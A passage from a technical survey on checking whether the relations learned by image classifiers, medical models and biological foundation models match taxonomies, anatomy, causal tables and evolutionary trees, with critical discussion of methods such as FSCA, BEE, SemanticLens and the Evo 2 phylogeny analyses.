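Bykov and colleagues compared these distances with four tables of expected distances. The first counts the steps between two classes in WordNet. The second, Leacock–Chodorow distance, simplifies to log(steps + 1), so it ranks all pairs in the same order as the first. The third, Wu–Palmer distance, also accounts for depth in the tree. The fourth uses Word2Vec, which learns word vectors from the contexts in which words appear, so it reflects co-occurrence rather than a taxonomy.

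Across eight ImageNet networks, the average correlation in the Mantel test ranged from 0.35 to 0.50, depending on the distance, and every result was significant. The correlation varied more between networks than between distances. With the layer-wise distance, it was 0.58 for a vision transformer and 0.30 for the small network ShuffleNetV2.

The researchers chose the settings for their distances by trying several on ResNet18, one of the eight networks in the average, and keeping those that gave the best agreement with these same four tables. Extreme-Activation distance had settings to tune, but Pearson distance, which is based on the ordinary correlation between two units' activations, had none, so some of the gap between them may come from tuning. Tuning for agreement can also make faults harder to find, because it favours settings that make mismatches look small. Bykov and colleagues warn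 against treating agreement as the final goal, since a network may use a sound strategy that differs from a person's.

They also ran a test in which the outliers were known. They trained a ResNet18 on 200 classes of photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits, then gave five standard outlier-detection methods only the distances between its outputs. The score is the AUC, which here is the probability that a method rates a digit's output as more unusual than a photograph's, so guessing would give 0.5.

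| Distance between outputs | Mean correlation with the four tables | Mean AUC for finding digits |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Spearman | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Minkowski (sum of absolute differences) | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Extreme-Activation, pairs | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Extreme-Activation, layer-wise | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic Extreme-Activation, pairs | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Synthetic Extreme-Activation, layer-wise | 0.40 | 0.76 |

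A distance measure's agreement with the taxonomy poorly predicted how well it found the digits. The synthetic distance for pairs agreed least with the four tables, yet came within 0.01 of the best AUC. The advantage over Pearson distance also depended on the outlier detector. With one of the five detectors, Pearson distance separated the digits perfectly as well. White digits on a black background are easy to tell from photographs, while a real spurious feature usually appears inside ordinary pictures of a class.

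### Watermark detectors

Bykov and colleagues then searched for outliers among the hidden units of widely reused networks. They applied the synthetic layer-wise distance to the 512 units just before ResNet18's output and inspected the most unusual 1%. The synthetic images for one unit looked like Chinese characters. To test whether the unit detected such characters, they added random ones as watermarks to copies of ordinary photographs. The unit's activation separated the marked copies from the originals with an AUC of 0.94, higher than any other unit's. The unit's nearest neighbours also responded to the characters. ImageNet has no class for watermarks, but some of its classes, including "carton", contain many watermarked pictures.

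In MobileNetV2, four of the 13 outliers looked like detectors of Chinese characters. In DenseNet121, one of the ten outliers did, and a longer list of 35 also contained a detector of Latin text. That unit still worked after the researchers retrained the whole network on chest X-rays, and its AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. In CLIP, the strongest outlier responded to white backgrounds, but the other five seemed to detect rare but legitimate things.

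These searches used no taxonomy. They rely on a spurious feature making a unit unusual, and Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that the searches would miss a feature that affects many units. Their broom and safe example is closer to a consistency test. The ResNet18 outputs for these two classes lie close together although the objects look nothing alike, and the photographs that activate both outputs have watermarks in common.

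### Searching for mismatched pairs

Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis (FSCA), a method from 2023, makes the search for such pairs systematic. It takes Extreme-Activation distance from the network and Wu–Palmer distance from WordNet. If D is the number of steps from the top of the tree and c is the most specific category that contains both a and b, the Wu–Palmer distance is

$$d_{WP}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{2D(c)}{D(a)+D(b)}$$

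For two classes at depth 8 with a common category at depth 6, the distance is 1 − 12/16, or 0.25. For two classes at depth 4 with a common category at depth 2, it is 0.5, although both pairs are four steps apart. The distance is therefore larger between broad categories than between narrow ones.

FSCA converts each distance to a percentile, the share of all pairs that are no farther apart. The contrast score is

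$$\text{contrast}(a,b) = P_{\text{WordNet}}(a,b) - P_{\text{network}}(a,b)$$

FSCA scores each pair of classes from −1 to 1. A high score means that the two classes are close in the network and far apart in WordNet. FSCA ranks the pairs for a person to inspect and doesn't test each one for significance, so it has no fixed rate of false alarms.

The evaluation of FSCA used two ImageNet networks with known watermark problems. In GoogLeNet, 21 outputs separated watermarked from clean images with an AUC above 0.9, forming 210 of the 499,500 possible pairs. DenseNet-161 had 22 such outputs, forming 231 pairs. Only the 2.5% of pairs closest in the network, about 12,500, were kept and ranked by contrast.

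The table compares their results with a random ordering of the same shortlist. The random figures count only the known pairs in the top 10,000, and would be higher if the shortlist contained others.

| Pairs inspected | GoogLeNet, by contrast | GoogLeNet, random order | DenseNet-161, by contrast | DenseNet-161, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | at least 4 | 0 | at least 3 |
| 5,000 | 38 | at least 21 | 32 | at least 17 |
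| 10,000 | 52 | at least 42 | 42 | at least 34 |

Most of the improvement over random selection came from shortlisting pairs by their similarity within the network. A random 12,500 of all the pairs in GoogLeNet would contain about five known ones, whereas the shortlist contained at least 52, a tenfold improvement. For DenseNet-161, the improvement was at least sevenfold. Ranking the shortlist with the taxonomy at most about doubled the number of known pairs in the first 5,000, and DenseNet-161's first 1,000 contained none. One likely reason the ranking didn't help more is that cartons, brooms and aprons are all man-made objects, so WordNet doesn't place them especially far apart.

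The developers also report that watermark pairs had significantly higher contrast scores than other pairs in both networks. This supports the taxonomy less than it seems to, because the score includes closeness in the network, which could produce the difference alone, and because the significance test treats pairs as independent although they share a small number of outputs. On the other hand, the experiment can't measure how many of the other highly ranked pairs were also spurious, because only the watermark pairs had a known answer.

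### Children, fishermen and snow leopards

FSCA's developers then used it to look for unknown faults in DenseNet-161. They took the closest 1% of pairs and spent about three hours inspecting the 1,000 with the highest contrast. One of these pairs was "diaper" and "rocking chair". Many of ImageNet's training pictures of rocking chairs show a child sitting in the chair, and ImageNet has no class for children. When the developers pasted a child onto a picture of a chair, the network's prediction shifted towards "rocking chair".

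The pair's contrast score was 0.35. Since the pair was among the closest 1% in the network, its WordNet distance must be at about the 35th percentile, so nearly two-thirds of all pairs are farther apart in WordNet. The taxonomy alone would hardly have made the pair look surprising. The discovery depended on the pair's closeness in the network and on a person looking at the pictures. As in the work on concept frustration, the explanation was a third concept missing from the list.

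They found a similar link between "reel" and two kinds of fish, "coho" and "barracouta". Many training pictures of these fish include the person who caught them, and the network gave a fish label to a picture of a fisherman with no fish in it. Like the pasted child, this mistake is better evidence than the distance because it shows an effect on the output. But both are single examples, so they do not show how often the network makes such mistakes.

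Other mismatches had harmless explanations. "Snow leopard" and "crossword puzzle" are close because both have black and white patterns, and "geyser" and "steam locomotive" are close because both produce clouds. A network can use these features without making an error. "Tiger" and "tiger cat" are close because the "tiger cat" class, meant for striped domestic cats, also contains mislabeled pictures of tigers.

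The developers attributed 32% of the 1,000 pairs to objects that often appear together, such as a crab on a plate, 12.3% to shared backgrounds such as snow, and 2.6% to unnatural factors such as watermarks. These unintended causes account for about half the pairs, though the developers caution that a single factor rarely explains a pair completely. A mismatch with WordNet is therefore only a reason to inspect the images.

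In a comparison of 78 ImageNet classifiers, the more accurate ones tended to have outputs closer to an ideal in which every pair is at right angles, a distance of 0.71 apart. Measuring closeness to this ideal also counts legitimate similarities between classes as defects. In a network that reached the ideal, all distances would be equal, so their correlation with any taxonomy would be undefined. Tests on the output layer may therefore become less informative as classifiers improve, even if earlier layers still group related classes together.

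### How well taxonomies fit

Some mismatches come from errors in the expected matrix. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026) examined an automatic method for matching the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs, to WordNet. The method included wrong senses of the word for 13 classes, such as sealing wax for "seal", a beam of light for "ray" and the home plate in baseball for "plate". Those 13 classes appear in 1,209 of the 4,950 pairs, so the mistakes could distort almost a quarter of the matrix. ImageNet avoids this problem because its classes come from WordNet.

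WordNet also contains mistakes. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) corrected its listing of the indigo bunting as a finch, since the bird belongs to the cardinal family. WordNet also places "tusker", an informal word for an elephant, directly under mammals, separate from the other elephants. Each such error can create several false mismatches.

A classifier may not need the relations that a taxonomy describes, even if the taxonomy is correct. In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) studied 13 models that, like CLIP, place pictures and text in a common space. They averaged the vectors for each class, then repeatedly merged the most similar groups to build a tree, which they compared with published taxonomies. Trees built from text vectors matched the taxonomies better than trees built from image vectors,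 one of which grouped birds with deer under the name "avifaunal". However, the image vectors were better at telling classes apart.

Because accuracy trades off against agreement with a taxonomy, a classifier with a lower whole-matrix score isn't necessarily worse. Text has an advantage in such a comparison because people write about whales as mammals, while photographs of whales look more like photographs of sharks than of most other mammals.

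Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared whole groups of classes with WordNet's categories, which preserves the hierarchical level that a table of distances loses. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabeled images. For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes that activated it, found the smallest WordNet category containing them all, and calculated what share of that category's classes were on the list.

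At layer 24, one feature responded to seven species of bird, about 12% of the birds in ImageNet. Ninety features at layer 36 responded to more than one class and completely covered a category, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. This is direct evidence that the model groups some things as WordNet does. But each autoencoder had 12,288 features, and some categories are tiny. ImageNet's only whales are the grey whale and the killer whale. A comparison with random categories of the same size would show how many complete matches to expect by chance.

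### Relations between attributes

Many classifiers also use attributes such as "white wing" or "grey tail", which have no ready-made taxonomy. In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) tested whether methods for representing attributes capture known relations between them. The two main methods are TCAV, which trains a linear probe for each attribute, and the concept embedding model (CEM), which learns a vector for each attribute while it learns the task. For CEM, the researchers averaged each attribute's vector over the pictures that have the attribute.

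They compared two sets of vectors by each attribute's nearest neighbours. If N(i) holds the t nearest neighbours of attribute i in one set and N′(i) those in the other, the distance between the sets, for k attributes, is

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{|N(i)\cap N'(i)|}{t}$$

The simplest test used handwritten digits, each always shown in its own colour, so the nearest neighbour of "2" should be the colour of the 2s. TCAV found the right neighbour every time, while CEM did so for 87% of attributes on average. TCAV's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the labels for "2" and for its colour mark exactly the same pictures, so both probes learn from identical data.

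Neither method was reliable on photographs of birds with 112 attributes or on artificial images of simple shapes. The nearest neighbours changed when the researchers repeated the training from a different random start or slightly altered the data. This is another reason to repeat the training before trusting a mismatch.

The study's standard for a correct relation was co-occurrence in the labels. This suits birds, where grey wings and grey tails often go together for biological reasons. It is less suitable for finding spurious features, which also co-occur with the right answer. In the coloured digits, for example, a strong link between "2" and its colour is correct by this standard, although a researcher who wants a network to recognise shapes would count it as a fault.

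Some systems let an expert correct attributes that the model predicts for an image. Raman and colleagues also tested filling in each remaining attribute from its nearest neighbours among the corrected ones. With neighbours based on co-occurrence, this improved bird classification when the expert supplied between 20% and 80% of the attributes. With neighbours from TCAV or CEM, accuracy fell by up to 10%.

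### Comparing classes with words

FSCA can find a pair only if both concepts are classes, so it linked diapers to rocking chairs, but a person had to notice that the concept connecting them was the child. Later methods can name the missing concept because they compare the network with text. In *Explaining Representations In Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Bykov's own work also moved in this direction, from relations among neurons to text labels for single neurons.

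Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, presented a method called BEE. It trains a linear classifier on the image vectors from CLIP, and each class's weights start as CLIP's vector for the name of the class. Training moves the weights towards whatever helps to recognise the class. BEE then collects words and phrases from automatic captions of the training pictures, and uses a language model and WordNet to remove those that name a class or something related to it. What remains should have no special link to any class. The score for class k and phrase c is

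$$s(k,c) = w_k\cdot v_c - \min_j\, (w_j\cdot v_c)$$

where w holds the class weights and v is CLIP's vector for the phrase. A high score means that the phrase is much closer to this class than to the class farthest from it. For "fire truck", one such phrase was "firemen".

The score uses the final weights, not how they changed during training. "Firemen" and "fire truck" are related in ordinary language, so they may have been close before the classifier was trained on any pictures. Păduraru and colleagues believe most of the links come from the training pictures, but acknowledge they can't formally separate these from links that come from language.

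They therefore tested the links on generated images, 1,000 for each description, after checking by hand that the images matched it.

| Animal in the picture | Addition | Correct without addition | Correct with addition | Absent class predicted instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
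| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

The firemen are the clearest case, because almost all the misclassified pictures were assigned to the class that BEE had predicted. With the shrimp, accuracy fell by 89 points but only 37% of the pictures were classified as lobsters, so other effects of the added food explain much of the drop. Adding an unrelated object of similar size would help separate these effects from the predicted confusion.

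Other ImageNet classifiers also made mistakes on the same pictures, but their error rates differed widely. With the firemen present, ResNet-50 recognised 30.1% of the peafowl, while the transformer Swin-B recognised 81.5%. Since these networks don't use CLIP's vectors, their errors are evidence that at least part of the problem lies in ImageNet.

BEE's phrases also helped in training. Păduraru and colleagues removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training data, so no examples remained that could correct the link between bird type and background. They then added a penalty that kept all classes equally close to each flagged phrase. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% for a penalty based on random phrases, which shows that most of the gain came from the particular links BEE had found. On celebrity portraits, however,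 the same method raised accuracy only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

SemanticLens, the method in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, compares individual neurons with text descriptions. It takes the image regions that most activate a neuron, runs them through a model such as CLIP, and averages the resulting vectors. It then measures how close that average is to the vectors for descriptions of valid and spurious features. A separate calculation estimates how much the neuron contributes to each prediction.

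The valid features for the class "ox" included curved horns and a wide muzzle. A ResNet-50 also relied on neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people, who often appear in ImageNet's pictures of oxen. "Ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the generated pictures that had all three but no ox. Real pictures of oxen still usually scored higher, with an AUC of 0.91. An audit of 26 more classes found spurious or background features in every one, such as snow for "shovel".

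SemanticLens measures distances between neurons in the space of a second model, CLIP, rather than in the network under test. A neuron that responds to zebra stripes and one that responds to a fish's stripes may be close together in CLIP's space even though the network uses them to tell the animals apart. The method can show that a network uses an unexpected feature, but the closeness of two neurons in CLIP's space does not show that the network relates them in the same way.

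In a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, SemanticLens found neurons for three spurious features: rulers, plasters and reddish skin. The researchers deleted 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output, but adding a red tint to images without melanoma still lowered accuracy by more than 20%. The network became much less sensitive to these features only after the researchers retrained it with artificial rulers, plasters and tints added to random images.

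## Anatomical, causal and evolutionary relations in medical and biological models

A medical model can go wrong by associating melanoma with irrelevant objects, such as rulers and plasters, or by linking a genuine finding to a disease that doesn't cause it. Researchers can check the relations a model has learned against well-established ones in medicine and biology, including how the body is laid out, which signs each disease causes and how species are related by evolution.

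Three studies of medical models come close to testing relational consistency, but their results bear on it only indirectly. They measure the models' answers, the weights of links between diseases and findings, and the effect of moving activations along a concept vector. None compares distances between organs or diseases with a matrix of expected distances. Studies of cells and species do compare internal distances with an outside standard.

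### Anatomy

In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that accept both images and text can tell where organs lie in a scan. They took 4,878 slices from abdominal CT scans, used a segmentation program to locate the organs, and asked yes-or-no questions such as whether the left kidney was below the stomach. They rotated and flipped the slices at random so that models could not rely on the usual layout of the body to answer correctly.

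Each answer to a question about left and right received two scores, one based on positions in the picture and the other on positions in a typical body.

| Model | Correct by the picture | Correct by typical anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.506 | 0.757 |
| Pixtral | 0.508 | 0.574 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.491 | 0.547 |
| Janus Pro | 0.490 | 0.493 |

All four models scored at chance when their answers were checked against the images, but GPT-4o's answers matched typical anatomy about three-quarters of the time. A model that used textbook anatomy to answer half the questions and guessed the rest would get almost the same two scores.

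GPT-4o could read positions when the question didn't name the organs. Wolf and colleagues put letters on the organs, and the model's accuracy rose from about 0.60 when the question included both the letters and the organ names to above 0.85 when it included only the letters. The names apparently prompted the model to answer from prior knowledge. Pixtral improved in a similar way with coloured dots. The evidence for Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro is weak, because both had trouble even with markers on a blank white background.

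A model like GPT-4o might do well on a consistency test if the researcher took the concept vectors from organ names. The result would show that the model encodes where organs usually are, but not that it uses the scan. Such a model could give the wrong organ positions for a patient whose liver is on the left, and a test based on distances would miss this error because distances are the same in a body and its mirror image. A better test would use scans in which surgery or a tumour has moved an organ, with a separate matrix of expected distances for each patient. If the model uses the scan, the distances between its concept vectors should change with the patient's anatomy.

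Wolf and colleagues tested general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025, so the accuracies are weak evidence of how well current systems or models trained for radiology would perform. The distinction between knowing anatomy and reading it from an image still applies to both.

### Causes

In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026) compared a model's links between findings and labels with a table of medical knowledge. The model first predicts 11 findings from an X-ray, such as an enlarged heart, and then infers six labels from them. Five labels are conditions, such as pneumonia or pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse), and the sixth means that the X-ray shows none of these conditions. A radiologist rated how strongly each label goes with each finding, and the table marks 10 of the 66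 possible links as strong, 11 as weak and 45 as absent.

The model describes how diseases produce findings. The probability of finding k, given the diseases y that a patient has, is

$$P(c_k = 1 \mid y) = 1 - (1-\lambda_k)\prod_{j:\,y_j=1}(1-\eta_{jk})$$

where η is the weight of the link from disease j to finding k, and λ is the chance that the finding appears for some other reason. To make a diagnosis, the model uses Bayes' rule to work back from the findings to the most probable combination of diseases.

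Rafferty and colleagues trained two versions on a dataset of 40,083 X-rays with their written reports. The guided version could use only the links in the radiologist's table, and its weights started from the radiologist's ratings. The unguided version could use every link, and all its weights started equal.

| Radiologist's rating | Links | Mean weight, guided | Mean weight, unguided |
|---|---|---|---|
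| Strong | 10 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Weak | 11 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Absent | 45 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The guided model's agreement with the table is partly circular, because its design sets absent links to zero and training only adjusted ratings that the radiologist supplied. The unguided model is the real test, and it passes on average, with the largest weights on strong links and the smallest on absent ones.

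Some of its individual links were implausible. The weight from pneumothorax to "unremarkable" was 0.46, which under the formula means that a patient with a pneumothorax has at least a 46% chance of a normal-looking X-ray. The weights to "unremarkable" from suspected cancer and heart failure were 0.34 and 0.28. These three links account for about a quarter of the total weight on the 45 absent links. As in the five-concept example, the average was acceptable despite a few serious mismatches.

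The labels may explain these links. Rafferty and colleagues used lists of phrases to derive both findings and diseases from the reports. A report that describes a pneumothorax and an unremarkable heart could therefore receive both labels. The model would then have learned an association that holds between the labels but is false of the disease. This link conflicts with the radiologist's table, but it would have matched an expected matrix based on co-occurrence in the same reports.

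The radiologist's table also improved the diagnoses. The guided model had an average AUC of 0.797, compared with 0.763 for the unguided one and 0.683 for an ordinary classifier that predicted labels directly from the images. But all the X-rays came from one dataset, and a single radiologist defined the findings and filled in the table.

Link weights retain the direction of causation, which a distance matrix loses. But here the researchers built that direction into both versions, so neither could have learned that a finding causes a disease. The comparison therefore tests which diseases and findings the model connects, but not whether it learned the direction of causation.

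### Correlation and reliance

Chest X-rays often have a marker in the corner to distinguish left from right, and its style varies between hospitals. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, imagine a model that detects pneumonia from cloudy areas in the lungs and ignores the marker. If an auditor tests it on images from a hospital where the marker and pneumonia usually appear together, the model's diagnoses will correlate strongly with the marker, although removing the marker would not change any of them.

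Distances have the same weakness, because averages over mostly the same patients will be close together whether or not the model relies on the marker.

Visual Concept Ranking, the method that Janizek and colleagues propose, measures how sensitive the answer is to each concept:

1. A separate image-and-text model scores how well each image matches each of thousands of words.
2. A linear regression predicts the scores for one word from the tested model's activations. The regression weights, scaled to length one, are the concept vector v.
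3. The gradient of the answer's log-probability S shows how much a small step along v would change the answer. The average over N images is the concept's score.
4. The researcher repeats the process on resampled images and applies the Bonferroni correction. With 20,000 words, a concept needs a p-value below 0.0000025.

The score for concept k is

$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla S(a_i)\cdot v_k$$

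where a is the activation vector for image i.

Suppose a model has two units, one for cloudy lungs and one for the marker, and its answer depends only on the first. If the regression assigns the marker entirely to the second unit, the marker's score is 0, no matter how strongly cloudy lungs and the marker are correlated in the images.

The regression may not separate them so cleanly, because it penalizes large weights. It needs this penalty because there are thousands of activations and only hundreds of images. If the two units correlate at 0.9, a moderate penalty (a tenth of the number of images, for units with a variance of 1) gives the marker a score of 0.30, compared with 0.96 for cloudy lungs. If the model discards the marker, the best remaining predictor of the marker is the unit for cloudy lungs, and both concepts get the same score. A high score therefore needs to be confirmed on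 altered images.

Janizek and colleagues checked the method on artificial images with known features, such as squares and circles. They trained copies of OpenFlamingo-4B with different correlations between features and labels, then measured how much each feature affected the answer. The method's scores correlated with these effects at 0.53 overall, and at more than 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features. It failed for the other two pairs, left versus right and top versus bottom, which is a serious limitation for anatomy, where position matters most.

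In another experiment, a feature was negatively correlated with the label in training but positively correlated with it in the test images, so the correct score was negative. Visual Concept Ranking got the sign right in 92% of 60 runs, compared with 18% for a method based on correlations between images and answers. This is strong evidence against relying on correlations, but it doesn't quite cover the marker example. The models in the experiment used the misleading feature, in the opposite direction to its correlation in the test images, whereas the imagined pneumonia model ignores the marker.

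Janizek and colleagues then examined how OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct judges whether a skin lesion is malignant. "Tattoo" and "purpura" (bleeding under the skin) were among the concepts that raised the probability of "malignant". The pictures that best matched these words showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. Adding ink dots to generated pictures of skin shifted the model's predictions towards "malignant". When the prompt contained solved examples, the dots still had this effect on dark skin but not on light skin. Reliance on a shortcut can therefore depend on the prompt and the patient's skin tone as well as on the model, so when computing distances from such a model, it is worth repeating the test with the prompts its users will write.

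OpenFlamingo-4B was also less likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture showed a face or scalp rather than plain skin. Body part and cancer are both legitimate concepts, so a list of known shortcuts might omit the link between them. An expected matrix built from real cancer rates for each body part could show whether the model exaggerates that link.

### Relations between cell types

Biologists can measure the activity of thousands of genes in a single cell. Single-cell foundation models train on millions of these measurements and turn each cell into a vector. Researchers average the vectors for each cell type and compare the distances between types, much as a consistency test does for concepts.

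The usual scores for these vectors are higher when cells of the same type are close together and cells from different laboratories or samples mix. In *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands*, Wang, Leskovec and Regev (2025) built a small network called Islander to show what these scores fail to measure, and trained it directly on the names of the cell types. On 11 collections of human cells, with over 3.5 million cells in total, Islander beat every established method on these scores.

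Islander achieved this by packing each cell type into a separate island, but the positions of the islands were largely arbitrary. In the developing lung, several kinds of fibroblast (a connective tissue cell) form a continuous series, which Islander broke up. When Wang and colleagues trained it three times, 14 different cell types appeared among the five nearest neighbours of one kind of fibroblast. When broader categories replaced the finest ones, Islander's overall score fell to 0.523, below the 0.557 of principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method with no neural network. A model can therefore identify every cell type correctly and still have almost no stable relations between them.

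Wang and colleagues proposed another score, scGraph, which compares the relations between cell types in a model's vectors with a consensus drawn from the data. To build the consensus, scGraph uses PCA to compute the relations separately in each batch of cells, then combines the results. The score detects clusters of cell types that are misplaced relative to one another, but the expected relations come from the same kind of data as the model's vectors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that scGraph also gives higher scores to vectors that resemble the output of PCA.

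Wu (2025), in *Biology-Driven Insights into the Power of Single-Cell Foundation Models*, introduced scGraph-OntoRWR, which brings in outside knowledge. "Onto" refers to the Cell Ontology, a public hierarchy of cell types, and "RWR" to a random walk with restart. An earlier paper, *Leveraging the Cell Ontology to classify unseen cell types*, used such walks to measure similarity within that hierarchy. A walker starts at cell type i. At each step, it returns to i with probability c, and otherwise moves to a random neighbour. In the long run, the share of time it spends at each cell type is

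$$p_i = c\,e_i + (1-c)\,W p_i$$

where W holds the probabilities of moving between neighbours and e is 1 at the starting type and 0 elsewhere. The similarity of two cell types is the cosine between their two lists of shares.

Unlike a count of steps, this measure reflects how crowded a branch is. Suppose c is 0.5 and a parent category has two subtypes and no other neighbours. The two subtypes then have a similarity of 0.45. If the parent has ten subtypes instead, any two of them are still two steps apart, but their similarity drops to 0.34 because a walker starting from one has more places to go and visits the other less often.

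The project's code, *scFM-Bench*, reports the original scGraph score alongside the new one. It gives the new score both as an average and for each cell type, so a researcher can see which types are out of place.

Wu compared six foundation models with simpler methods, using the score as one of 12 measures. The tasks included naming cell types, identifying cancer cells and predicting sensitivity to drugs. No foundation model was consistently the best. The foundation models were robust across many uses, but simpler models adapted more efficiently to particular datasets, especially when computing power was limited. These rankings combine very different measures, so they don't establish that a model closer to the ontology is more useful.

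A model's agreement with the ontology may also come from its input. *Leveraging the Cell Ontology* found that cell types with similar descriptions tend to have similar gene activity, and that descriptions are more alike for neighbours in the ontology (average similarity 0.67) than for types four steps apart (0.49). Comparing the model with the raw measurements is especially important here, because *Parameter-free representations outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* found that methods with few or no fitted parameters often equalled or beat foundation models at tasks such as classifying cells.

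### Relations between genes

*What topological and geometric structure do biological foundation models learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shows how much such controls can matter. An AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses, mostly about the single-cell model scGPT. Many concerned whether genes that public databases list as regulating one another are close together inside the model.

The main confound is co-expression, the tendency of two genes to be active in the same cells. Co-expressed genes end up close together whether or not one regulates the other. Kendiukhov therefore grouped gene pairs with similar co-expression and similar numbers of known links, and shuffled the labels "regulates" and "does not regulate" only within those groups. This is the same remedy as shuffling concepts within families. A stricter test required a result to exceed the highest threshold from any kind of shuffle.

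Of the 111 hypotheses about specific kinds of structure, about 27 passed their first control, 21 were inconclusive and 63 failed. Fewer than 15 passed the strictest test, and the reliable signal was mostly in immune tissue. For example, measuring the distance between genes along the curved surface they lie on, rather than in a straight line, improved detection of regulatory gene pairs by only 0.013 AUC.

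Distances between genes in scGPT correlated at 0.75 with those in another model, Geneformer. Kendiukhov takes agreement between separately trained models as strong evidence that the structure reflects real biology. But both models learn from gene activity, so they could agree because both reflect co-expression. Their agreement makes it less likely that the structure is an accident of training, but it does not show which biological relation the distances represent.

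### The tree of life in Evo 2

The Arc Institute trained the model Evo 2 to predict the next letter in DNA, using over nine trillion letters of DNA and RNA. The interpretability company Goodfire compared distances between species in the model's internal representations with the evolutionary tree of more than 2,400 species of bacteria. The expected distance between two species was the total length of the branches connecting them.

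A small replication, *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), describes the procedure. The researchers run several stretches of each genome through the model, about 5% of the genome in all, and average the activations in layer 24. This gives one vector per species. They then measure distance in three ways:

- The cosine distance compares two species directly.
- The geodesic distance follows the curved surface on which the species lie. Each species is joined to its 27 nearest neighbours, and the distance is the length of the shortest route through these links.
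- The fitted distance uses a flat subspace. Training finds a projection from 4,096 dimensions to ten in which the angles between species match the tree as closely as possible.

| Distance inside Evo 2 | Type of correlation | Goodfire | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Spearman | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Geodesic | Pearson | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Fitted subspace | Pearson | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The replication confirms some relation to the tree but does not establish how strong it is. Its team had four and a half days and one graphics processor. Goodfire had not specified which species it used, and the team took 2,458 species from three files of the training data, a sample that may have covered the tree unevenly.

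The fitted correlations need careful interpretation because the projection was trained to match the tree. The replication measured its 0.50 on the same species used for fitting, and it had fewer species than dimensions, so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence. The low score may reflect incomplete training or the limits of ten dimensions more than anything about Evo 2. Goodfire's 0.98 is much better evidence because Goodfire held out whole branches of the tree, about a fifth of the species, and tested the projection on them.

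### DNA composition as a rival explanation

Even a correlation of 0.98 does not show that the model represents ancestry. Related species have similar DNA, so a model that gives similar DNA similar vectors will produce distances that follow the evolutionary tree.

One reply is that Goodfire's method averages over scattered stretches of each genome, so two species seldom contribute the same gene and the match can't come from comparing their genes letter by letter. But averaging preserves a genome's overall composition, such as its share of the letters G and C or the frequency of each codon (a group of three letters that usually codes for one building block of a protein). Codon frequencies differ between species and tend to be similar in relatives.

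A simple calculation shows how well composition could imitate a tree. Suppose that k features of composition drift at random along the branches, independently and at the same rate σ². For two species separated by a total branch length t, the squared distance d² between their compositions has

$$E[d^2] = k\sigma^2 t, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{SD}(d^2)}{E[d^2]} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

On average, the squared distance is proportional to the distance in the tree. With only one feature, such as the share of G and C, the random variation is 141% of the average and the tree is hard to see. With 60 features, about the number of codons, the variation falls to 18%. Real features are not independent, and unrelated species can come to have similar compositions, so real distances would match the tree less closely. But a model would not have to learn anything about ancestry to get a high correlation.

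Finding the relation to the tree in a compact, low-dimensional part of the model is only weak evidence that the model uses it, because projection preserves distances fairly well. If the full vectors already follow the tree, a random projection to ten dimensions changes each distance by only about 22%. (The same formula, with k as the number of dimensions, gives 45% for the squared distance, about twice the error in the distance itself.) A compact subspace that preserves the tree could therefore exist in a model that never uses it.

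Evo 2 may have learned about the tree partly from labels in its training data, and not from DNA alone. According to the replication, one part of that data contains labels giving the bacterium's place in the taxonomy, inserted about every 131,000 letters. The team avoided stretches with labels when they computed their vectors, but the model had already trained on labeled data.

Two experiments would help separate these explanations. A researcher could compute distances from codon frequencies alone and control for them in a partial correlation to see how much agreement with the tree remains. The significance test would need to account for families, since composition and the vectors both follow the tree. The researcher could also scramble each genome while preserving its composition and run it through Evo 2. If the model's distances still follow the tree, composition is enough to explain the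 match.

### Trees from protein models

A model's distances can also correlate highly with the true ones when its tree is wrong. For example, eight species might form two groups of four, each made up of two pairs of sister species, with a distance of 1 within a pair, 2 between pairs in the same group, and 6 between groups. A model might separate the two groups correctly but match every species with the wrong sister. Its distances would still correlate at 0.97 with the true ones, although four of the five internal branches of its tree would be wrong.

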